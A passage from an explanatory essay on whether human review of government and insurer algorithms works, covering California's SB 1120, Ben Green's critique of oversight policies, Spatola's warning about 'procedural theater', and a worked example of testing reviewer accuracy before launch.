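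This closely matches what critics say was missing at naviHealth and Cigna. However, SB 1120 would not have helped most naviHealth patients, because federal law largely shields Medicare Advantage plans from such state rules. The law also sets no minimum time for each review. A physician who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has clearly not considered 50 medical histories, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether one who spends two minutes on each file has done so.

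### Can review justify a poor system?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who also worked on the pretrial experiment mentioned above, thinks many such rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, he says, because officials can point to the human reviewer whenever someone raises a concern.

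Agudo and colleagues observe that people credit the algorithm when a system works and blame the human overseer when it fails. They also cite Green's point that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is accurate can be harder than making a prediction oneself.

The argument's first step is too strong if it means people can never provide useful oversight. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions much better than beginners did. Both groups had relevant experience, and the hotline staff also had information the tool lacked. Few of the workplaces described so far give reviewers much experience or extra information, and some give them no time to use what they have.

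Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, accepts much of the criticism but wants to improve human review rather than abandon it. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a reviewer is present but too constrained to act as a safeguard. He wants agencies to check whether staff can realistically scrutinize a system's output under time pressure and still detect failures after long exposure to the system, and to make sure they can use their right to override it. Long exposure matters because, in his own research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

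Like Spatola, Green would accept human review where there is evidence that it works. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show that its proposed oversight is effective, and submit both claims to public scrutiny before it starts. In practice, they disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green's rule would make the agency wait, whereas a rule that merely requires a reviewer lets it go ahead.

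An agency could gather some of that evidence in a trial before launch. Suppose its staff review 1,000 old cases with known answers, at their normal pace, using a score that is right on 900 of them. If they correct the score 50 times and wrongly override it 30 times, they finish with 920 right answers. That gain is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. If they do each 40 times, the review has added delay without improving accuracy, and the agency should not present it to the public as a safeguard. Even the better result leaves 80 people with a wrong decision, and the agency would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.
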